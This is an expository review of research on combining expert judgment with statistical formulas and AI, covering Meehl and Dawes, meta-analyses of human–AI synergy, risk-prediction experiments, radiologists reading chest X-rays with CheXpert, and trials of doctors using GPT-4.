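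The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that researchers could compare. The committee had also chosen these students, so its ratings probably covered a narrow range, which tends to lower a correlation. This is a form of the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. The rows above support the same conclusion and don't depend on an admissions committee's choices in the same way.

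### People choose and code, the formula combines

Dawes still saw a need for experts. He argued that people are good at knowing what to look for and at coding it, or turning what they see into a score, but bad at combining the scores. His clearest example is a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, scored several of its features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but when Einhorn put the scores for the separate features into a regression, they did predict survival. The test was somewhat hard on the doctors, because they were rating severity, which is not quite the same thing as survival time.

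The same division of work can help when people disagree about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the main concerns were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight them, so Hammond and Adelman used equal weights. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. Nobody measured whether the choice was right, as one can with a prediction, but the method kept the policymakers' value judgments separate from the experts' technical ones.

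Machine learning has since automated much of the coding. The neural networks that Steyvers and colleagues tested worked directly from photographs, and the language models that beat neuroscientists in the study by Yáñez and colleagues worked from the text of abstracts, so no expert had to score the features of each case. People still have to decide which outcome the system should predict, but designers can no longer assume that a person must read the raw material. We also can't tell from the old studies how well a new system will do, because a large neural network is very different from a sum of ten test scores.

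### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the strongest argument for letting experts override a formula. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put his chance of going near zero, while the formula still gives 90%. The broken leg is private information of a kind that designers can't easily build into the formula, because there are too many rare events to list in advance.

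Meehl accepted that experts can notice exceptions to a formula, but he argued for counting how often they are right when they claim to have found one. If the formula has been right more often in those cases, an expert's confidence is not a reason to override it.

Suppose a colleague overrides the formula on 100 different Fridays, each time predicting that the professor will stay at home. On 10 of them he has a broken leg or something equally decisive. On the other 90 he has only a cold or some other minor trouble, and he goes out on 81 of them, which is his usual rate. The colleague is right on the 10 real exceptions and, by luck, on 9 of the rest, so her overrides correct 19 errors but replace 81 correct predictions with wrong ones. To break even, about 44 of the 100 exceptions would have to be real. If the formula is right with probability p on ordinary cases, overriding it improves accuracy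 only when the share of real exceptions is above (p − ½)/p. When p is 0.6, one real exception in six is enough to break even, so an expert can make more false exceptions without reducing accuracy where the formula is less reliable.

Experts seem to decide too often that a case is an exception to the statistical rule (a "broken leg"). The imitation studies suggest this because judges were less accurate when they departed from their own usual policy. Dawes also describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", but neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any judge who did better than the formula.

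This evidence is indirect, however. In the imitation studies, participants saw only the scores that the formula used, so they had no chance to find a decisive fact that it left out. A 1966 review by Sawyer is more relevant because it included studies in which experts had extra information, such as interviews. It still found no advantage for the experts. But they made every prediction themselves, whereas someone who overrides a formula can accept most of its answers and change only a few. A proper test needs records of actual overrides, such as those by court judges who see a risk score or planners who adjust a sales forecast.

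### What a contest leaves out

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's does not show how well the two would do together. If their errors fall on different cases, as many did for the radiologist and the algorithm in the earlier example, some combination might be more accurate than either alone. We can't tell from the average accuracies of Burgess's tally and the psychiatrists how often one was right where the other was wrong. An expert who is less accurate than a formula overall can still improve its decisions or make them worse.

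Many of the studies also withheld information that experts normally have. The psychologists in Goldberg's study saw 11 scores from a personality test and never met the patients. The study was a fair test of whether psychologists or a statistical rule combined those scores better, but it is weak evidence about which should make the diagnosis.

The predicted outcomes were also often of modest importance. Dawes admitted that grades and diagnoses are "short-term and unprofound", but replied that critics had had 25 years to show that experts predict more important outcomes better than formulas do, and had failed. Even the formulas that outperformed experts left most of the variation unexplained. A formula with a correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variance in faculty ratings. One dean, told that the formula's correlation was twice the committee's, wrote that "twice nothing is nothing".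 Dawes answered that the dean was assuming someone could predict the remaining variation, when much of it might depend on chance.

A formula can also lose its advantage over experts with time, because it relies on future cases resembling past ones. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades.

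Few institutions simply chose between experts and a formula. Dawes knew of four American universities that used a formula to select students, and all four used it only to screen applicants. People then made the final choice among those who scored above the cut-off. Comparing a formula with a committee does not test this arrangement.

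## Controlled experiments on people advised by an algorithm

To test advice directly, researchers give people cases with known answers, show them an algorithm's recommendation for each one, and count how often they decide correctly. A complete experiment measures accuracy on the same task for the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person with the algorithm's advice. Some researchers have each participant work either with or without advice, while others have everyone do both. Participants usually see the recommendation while they are still deciding, but in some experiments they answer first, then see it and may change their answer.

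Many researchers don't measure how the algorithm performs alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues, who found 53 articles that reported results for the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person with advice. The person with advice did best in only 16 of them. This kind of count treats tiny and large gains the same, and gives a study of 20 people as much weight as a study of 2,000. A meta-analysis avoids both problems by averaging the effect sizes and giving more weight to the more precise ones.

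### The pooled results

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria, which included reporting all three measurements. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several kinds of advice or scored performance in several ways. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input.

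The experiments used different units, such as percentages of correct answers, errors in dollars and ratings of quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ people have average scores M₁ and M₂, and s is their pooled standard deviation, the usual formula is

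g = (1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂)/s.

Suppose 50 people with advice average 70% correct and a comparison group of 50 averages 74%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, g is about −0.40. If it is only 5 points, the same gap gives a g of about −0.79. Because g measures the gap relative to the spread of scores, a reader can't convert it into a number of errors without knowing that spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

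On average, people with advice did better than people without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments did not find synergy. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, advice would raise a person's accuracy by about six points and still leave it about two points below that of the better one alone.

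The figure for augmentation is probably somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, a pattern that can arise when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy. The synergy figure may be slightly too low, because the comparison is with either the people alone or the algorithm alone, whichever scored higher in the experiment, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate true performance. The distortion should be small unless the two were close in performance.

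The effects also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that the true effects on synergy had a variance of 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. The combination beat both the person and the algorithm working alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy. Synergy was therefore fairly common, even though the average effect was a loss.

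### Which party was better alone

The table shows how synergy varied with the relative skill of the two parties and the type of task. A positive g means the combination beat the better party.

| Comparisons | Effect sizes | g for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Algorithm better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
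| Creating something | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Relative skill made the largest difference. The algorithm was better than the person in two-thirds of the comparisons, which largely explains why the overall average is negative. A simple average of the first two rows, which gives equal weight to tasks where the person was better and tasks where the algorithm was better, is −0.04. The overall figure of −0.23 therefore reflects the researchers' choice of tasks as well as how people use advice. The average could fall further as algorithms improve, because more tasks will move from the first row to the second.

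The result for creative tasks, such as writing a text, is less certain because its interval includes zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines a part that needs human insight with routine work that a machine can do at least as well. But in these tasks the combination beat the algorithm by much more (g = 1.07) than it beat the person (g = 0.52), so the algorithms of the time were probably weaker than the people. The apparent advantage of creative work may therefore partly reflect the finding about relative skill.

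Tasks that required a numerical answer had the worst result (g = −0.81, from 24 effect sizes), although in theory synergy is easier to achieve on such tasks. The algorithms were probably so much better than the people that this advantage didn't help. The combination outperformed the unaided person by 0.91 but underperformed the algorithm by 0.77.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows the effect of the relative skill of people and algorithms with most other things held constant. The researchers used the same interface, pool of participants and algorithm accuracy (73%) for three tasks, two of which Vaccaro and colleagues compare. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, so the algorithm would have done better by itself. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of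 the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either people or the algorithm alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when the algorithm. The example fits this idea, but part of the pattern could arise without any difference in that ability. If the person's and the algorithm's errors were independent, only the algorithm would be right on about 33% of the hotel reviews, and only the person on 15%. For the birds, the figures would be 14% and 22%.

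Someone who treats advice the same way in both tasks might keep her answer nine times out of ten when she is right and the algorithm is wrong, and switch half the time when the algorithm is right and she is wrong. She would score 70% on the reviews and 86% on the birds. The same habit of favouring her own answer would therefore lose accuracy where the algorithm is better and produce synergy where she is better. On these assumptions, better judgment would be needed to explain only the rise from 86% to the 90% that the real participants scored on the birds.

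### Whether people can tell whom to trust

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested more directly how people judge themselves and the algorithm. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group of 1,156 estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Another group of 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant read 40 profiles of real people and gave each a probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

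Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. The table shows four of these conditions and the algorithm's own score.

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participant sees the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
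| Participant predicts first, then sees it and predicts again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Participant sees it, then learns the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In one of the other two conditions, the answer form started at the algorithm's prediction, and in the other, participants saw an explanation of the prediction. Neither condition differed reliably from simply showing the prediction. Every group that received advice did worse than the algorithm alone.

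At the end, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions and the accuracy of the algorithm. Green and Chen checked each of the following relationships ten times, once for each of the five conditions with advice in each of the two tasks. More confident participants never predicted reliably better, and in two checks they predicted worse. Participants who saw the algorithm do well never rated it as reliably more accurate, and in three checks they rated it as less accurate. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's better predictions in one check, less weight in three, and showed no reliable difference in the other six.

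These findings support part of Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation, since people who were less accurate than the algorithm could not tell when to trust it. They can't show whether more skilled people would do better, because the algorithm outperformed the average participant in both tasks. But the participants who predicted better were not more confident, as they should have been if more skilled people were generally better at judging their own accuracy.

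Some of the tests were also very hard to pass. If the algorithm gives a defendant a 30% risk, its prediction scores 0.91 if he stays out of trouble and 0.51 if he doesn't. To rely on the algorithm more when it scores well, a participant would have to foresee what the defendant would do. There was also little variation in the algorithm's accuracy for participants to notice, since it differed between them only because they saw different sets of 40 profiles.

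Participants saw the same facts as the algorithm, plus the defendant's race and gender in the pretrial task, so they had few good reasons to depart from its predictions. Groups that more often copied the algorithm's number tended to score higher. The experiment is a good test of whether people can improve on a formula by looking at the same data again, but it provides little evidence about people who know a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks.

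Participants also followed the algorithm to different degrees for black and white defendants. Green and Chen looked at cases where the algorithm predicted a higher risk than unaided people did. Participants who simply saw the prediction moved 50% of the way towards it for black defendants but only 12% for white defendants. When participants made their own prediction first, the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7. The algorithm did not use race. But the black defendants in the sample had more prior arrests on average, so race may not account for the whole difference.

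### Explanations and outcome feedback

Designers often add explanations to help people spot an algorithm's mistakes. An explanation could also reduce correlation neglect, because a person who sees that the algorithm has already counted a defendant's earlier arrests has less reason to count them again. Green and Chen gave participants lists of the facts that had raised or lowered the predicted risk, but the lists did not improve participants' accuracy. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, synergy was nearly the same with explanations (g = −0.25) as without them (g = −0.21).

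Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that explanations help only when people can learn whether to believe them. They re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case or at least at intervals. Only 10 studies, which supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes, gave such feedback. The table shows their estimates of synergy, each with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model.

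| Effect sizes | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

In experiments that gave participants explanations, there was a gain when they also received feedback and a loss when they didn't. The loss is the firmer result, because the range for the gain includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between the two at 0.60, with a range from 0 to 0.94. In the experiments with explanations, the data were about 21 times as probable if feedback made a difference as if it didn't. The ratio was only 2.4 for all the experiments together and 0.6 for those without explanations, which is slight evidence against any effect.

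None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others as part of the experiment. The studies with feedback may therefore have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks or a weaker algorithm. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding to their model each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But ten studies are too few to separate many overlapping causes, and one image-classification study may have supplied up to 48 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback.

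Green and Chen randomly assigned feedback, and it made people less accurate. Participants matched the algorithm's prediction in 43% of their first cases with defendants, before any feedback, but in only 26% of later cases on average. They also became much more likely to predict a risk of exactly 0%, apparently because seeing yes-or-no outcomes led them to treat the question as a yes-or-no one. But 0% is the wrong prediction for a defendant with a 30% risk, even though such a defendant will usually cause no trouble.

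The two findings can both be true if the effect of feedback depends on the task. When people label images, feedback gives them the right answer, and after enough images they may learn which kinds the algorithm gets wrong. When they estimate a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether the estimate was good. Berger and colleagues also expect noisy or delayed feedback to hinder learning. A proper test of their argument would randomise both feedback and explanations, on tasks with definite answers.

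Participants in Green and Chen's study learned from the algorithm's predictions. The initial predictions of people who then saw the algorithm's number scored 0.772 on defendants and 0.799 on loans. People who never saw the algorithm's predictions scored 0.750 and 0.757. Both groups made these predictions without advice on that case, so the difference probably came from seeing the algorithm's numbers on earlier cases. People seem to have learned more about these uncertain events from the algorithm's probabilities than from the actual outcomes.

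### How far the laboratory is from a job

All 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded came from laboratory or online settings. In 332 of them, participants took part in a single session, and the median number of cases was 30. A radiologist may see the same algorithm's output on thousands of images, so a short experiment may underestimate both how well she can learn its weaknesses and how careless she becomes after months of sound advice.

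Online task workers produced 164 of the 370 effect sizes. Their results were somewhat worse than those of other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. In 65 cases, the researchers made up or staged the advice instead of using a working algorithm. This let them control the errors precisely, but invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than those of a real system.

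Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that many experiments score only overall accuracy, which gives no extra weight to rare but disastrous errors. The experiments don't represent every way of dividing the work, since only three of the 106 gave people and algorithms separate subtasks fixed in advance.

### Experiments with generative AI

The search by Vaccaro and colleagues ended in June 2023, so it covers little work with large language models. The average g for synergy showed some signs of improvement, rising from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023.

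Later experiments do not continue this trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled only experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in many fields, including medicine. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers removed experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20.

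The figure for synergy is based on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments. The other 91% of the effect sizes have no reported results for the AI working alone. These missing results matter more as models improve. In the experiments that did test the AI alone, people gained much more from its help when it performed better than they did.

For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a model from a different company checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes. Still, the main result closely resembles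 the one the researchers had earlier reached by hand. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that were no longer the best available by 2026.

In this analysis, unlike the earlier one, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work also showed larger gains over unaided people, as well as better results on synergy. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments differed in other ways too. They treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments. The finding on explanations concerns augmentation, meaning gains over unaided people, so it doesn't show that explanations help people beat the AI.

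Creative work remains the most promising area for synergy. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI working alone did about equally well on creative tasks, while AI was clearly ahead on decisions. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, also found similar creative performance on average, with a moderate advantage for AI mainly when the model was GPT-4. They found small but consistent gains when people and AI worked together. If people and AI are about equal, a gain over one is nearly a gain over both. But AI can be much better on some tasks and much worse on others, yet equal on average, so researchers still need to score its unaided work on each task.

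## Doctors working with AI

Doctors are a harder test for algorithmic advice than online task workers, because they have years of training and often have information about a patient that an algorithm lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with doctors, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions. They saw the image alone, the image with an AI system's predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or all three.

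The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that gives a probability for each of 14 conditions. It uses only the image, so radiologists who received the patient's history had information the model lacked. Before starting, participants read how the model had performed against other radiologists and looked at 50 sample images with its output.

The 324 cases came from the records of Stanford University's hospitals. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly when an X-ray looks suspicious, which creates a selective-labels problem. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to judge every case from the image and the history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the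 five specialists, so a radiologist who noticed something they had all missed would score lower. The main results held when the researchers defined the standard differently, for example by using only the cases on which the specialists were clear.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases each, 15 under each condition. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they could forget it. The last 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. In the two smaller groups, the researchers could compare the same person's readings of the same image with and without the AI's predictions.

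### An accurate adviser that did not help on average

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the AI or a radiologist gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings added information to the AI's.

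The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average their readings came no closer to the specialists' verdict and took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from that verdict by 4.0%.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, and the bonus did not significantly change the effects. The participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the images.

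On average, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a probability close to zero, but less accurate when the probability was middling. Predictions also helped in cases where the radiologist would have been unsure without them, and hurt where she would have been confident that nothing was wrong. A person who used evidence perfectly would never do worse on average for having seen a prediction, because she could ignore it if it was uninformative.

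### Two errors in using the predictions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist changes her mind. Let H be her odds that the condition is present before she sees the prediction. Let L be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Her new odds N are then given by

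log N = b × log L + d × log H.

Someone who updates perfectly has b and d equal to 1, and calculates L after allowing for what she already knows from the image. The radiologists showed automation neglect, with an estimated b of 0.26 against a d of 0.88. The model also fitted best when it assumed that they treated the AI's evidence as unrelated to their own, which indicates correlation neglect, the double counting described in the section on theory.

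A radiologist with only automation neglect moves in the right direction but stops too early, so the AI's prediction can't make her worse. Correlation neglect can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts the probability for one patient at 50% because of a shadow on the image. The AI gives 30%. If the AI has extracted everything from the image that she has, and more, she should lower her estimate to 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the prediction taken by itself looks like evidence for the condition, with an L of about 3.9. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate to 59%.

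The radiologists did something like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI's prediction than without it. Under the researchers' model of perfect updating, they would have reported lower ones. Urging doctors to trust the AI more might not solve the problem. If the radiologist in the example gave the prediction full weight but still counted the shadow twice, her estimate would rise to 79%.

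Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the effect double counting should have on them. The table shows how the predictions changed the distance, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict; negative numbers are improvements.

| Where double counting should lead | Share of readings | Observed change | Change with perfect updating |
|---|---|---|---|
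| the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, while perfect updating would have brought readings nearly eight points closer to the specialists' readings. Some of that potential gain may have little to do with the AI, because the calculation also corrects radiologists' own probability estimates when they are too high or too low.

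The researchers had not registered this model in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the basic comparison of the four conditions. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a probability near zero. This doesn't fit a rival explanation the researchers tested, that fear of liability makes radiologists raise their estimates but never lower them.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. In later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy improved more. That fits Green and Chen's finding that people advised by an algorithm could not tell how well they themselves were doing.

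### Why the best design kept them apart

Since the AI's advice helped on some images and harmed on others, a hospital could decide image by image whether to show it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Their method is a deferral rule like those Mozannar and Sontag studied, but it adds a third option and sorts cases only by the AI's predicted probability.

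The calculation requires dollar values for errors and time. The researchers estimated from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and of the AI's at zero, then varied the dollar cost of a miss. A radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of 10 misses per 100 cases to cover her fee if a miss costs $100, but only one per 1,000 if a miss costs $10,000.

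For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case when a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share decided by radiologists should grow, levelling off at 51%. The AI should still decide the other 49% even when the radiologist's time hardly matters, because a radiologist would not improve those decisions. Radiologists should decide most of their cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

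A radiologist working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent in harm to 12.4 misses per 100 cases. Dividing cases between AI and radiologists to minimise errors reduced this harm and saved $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. Giving every case to a radiologist with AI assistance, which is how most approved products work, cost more and produced more errors than this division.

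This result depends on radiologists using the AI's prediction imperfectly. If they updated on it perfectly, a designer would never withhold it from them. The radiologist and the AI would work together on most cases once a miss is expensive, although the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone when a miss costs $10,000. Training that stopped the double counting could therefore change the best design, but the experiment did not test any.

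Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed a slightly different arrangement. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he would have the AI read the cases where its prediction is confident and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's output only when they are unsure. This draws on a second finding from the experiment, that advice helped radiologists who were unsure. It also relies on clinicians to recognise when they are unsure, and some are better at that than others.

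The researchers calculated the division of cases after the experiment, for one condition at a time, from readings of an ordinary mixture of patients, so nobody in the experiment worked under either arrangement. They acknowledge that a radiologist who knows the AI has already removed the clear cases may read the rest differently. Their rule also treats all radiologists the same, although 22% were more accurate than the AI and could presumably take more of the cases.

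The image model's age also matters, since CheXpert was seven years old when this version of the paper appeared. A more accurate model would probably take over more cases, and one that could read the clinical history would have some of the information that only the radiologists have now. According to the paper, the history is hard to use in training because somebody must check the text by hand to protect patients' privacy. The obstacles are cost and law, so the radiologists' advantage from the history may not last. A newer model is less likely to stop radiologists from double counting, since they and the model would still be looking at the same image.

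### Language models on written cases

A chatbot can read a patient's history, and in the trials of language models the doctor and the AI usually worked from the same written case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. All could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. A random half could also use GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

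The doctors named three possible diagnoses for each case, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing which group the answer came from. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

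These figures show neither clear augmentation nor any sign of synergy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases, and its estimated 16-point lead over the doctors without AI has an interval from 2 to 30.

GPT-4 also had help when it worked "alone", because the researchers developed its instructions over several rounds and then pasted in each case with its questions. The doctors received no training in writing instructions, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. Some may have failed to get answers as good as the researchers got, rather than ignoring good advice. Others may have stuck to their first impression or dismissed a correct suggestion. The trial did not test any of these explanations, which call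 for different remedies.

A second trial by the same group tested how doctors manage patients, meaning how they decide what to do once they have some idea of the problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors up to five cases, again with or without GPT-4. *Nature Medicine* later published the trial as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. This time the doctors with GPT-4 did better, averaging 43.0% against 35.7% without it, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. The scores look low because the graders' list of acceptable points was deliberately exhaustive.

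There was therefore no clear difference between the assisted doctors and the model alone, though the interval was wide, running from 9 points in the model's favour to about 7 in the doctors'. The model improved the doctors' performance (augmentation), but there is no evidence that the two together did better than the model alone (synergy).

The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model led them to pause and consider the patient's circumstances. If so, doctors might get part of the gain without the model by spending two more minutes thinking. The scoring may also have favored the doctors with GPT-4. Graders gave credit for good points and took nothing off for bad ones, so a doctor could gain marks by copying items from the model's long answers.

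*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review from October 2026, notes that differences in the tasks, the information, the scoring and the way doctors used the model could each explain why language models appeared to help doctors with management but not with diagnosis. Within the management trial, the assisted doctors' estimated gain was larger on questions about diagnosis (12.1 points) than on questions about management (6.1 points), which does not fit well with the idea that the models help only with management.

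### Whether the AI or the doctor answers first

If doctors did badly in the first trial because they were poor at questioning the model, a better-designed conversation should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 doctors and the same diagnostic cases. They set up a version of GPT-4 to produce its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and summarize where the two agreed and disagreed. The doctors only had to paste in the case. One group consulted the AI from the start, and the other answered first and then revised.

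Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first. The researchers compared both scores with the 75% that the second group scored before seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the overall scores don't show which order is better. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Neither group beat the AI alone, which scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results section.

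Green and Chen found the opposite, with participants scoring slightly higher when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. This may be because the order affects how much of the advice people adopt. When the AI is much better than the doctor, an order that makes her adopt more of its advice will raise her overall score, even if she also abandons some correct answers. With a weaker AI, the same order could lower her score. The trial therefore gives little support for a general rule that doctors should see the AI's answer before forming their own.

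Asking the doctor first is meant to keep the two opinions independent, which in theory accounts for much of the benefit. But the doctors in this group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, it often seemed not to, judging by the transcripts. Its opinion could then repeat the doctor's mistake and seem to confirm it independently. A hospital can avoid this by running the model on the case before anyone enters an opinion.

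Doctors who answered before consulting the AI revised their answers sensibly afterward. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in only 12. But no comparison group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

A meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of people and AI in health care also provides evidence on the order in which people and AI should work. As *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises it, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other.

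### Trials from 2026

ALLIANCE, a trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues with 82 doctors at seven hospitals, shows why the missing comparison matters. The doctors diagnosed complex rheumatology cases, then consulted either Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system, or conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. Without the second group, the AI result would have looked like a success.

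However, the doctors with the AI took 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206. The slower doctors misdiagnosed just as many patients, so the time saved could let doctors see more patients or spend longer with each, though Yesil Science treats the speed as a danger because it means faster misdiagnoses. The researchers also found overconfidence and too much reliance on the AI, which is worrying because both could matter more on cases where its advice is worse.

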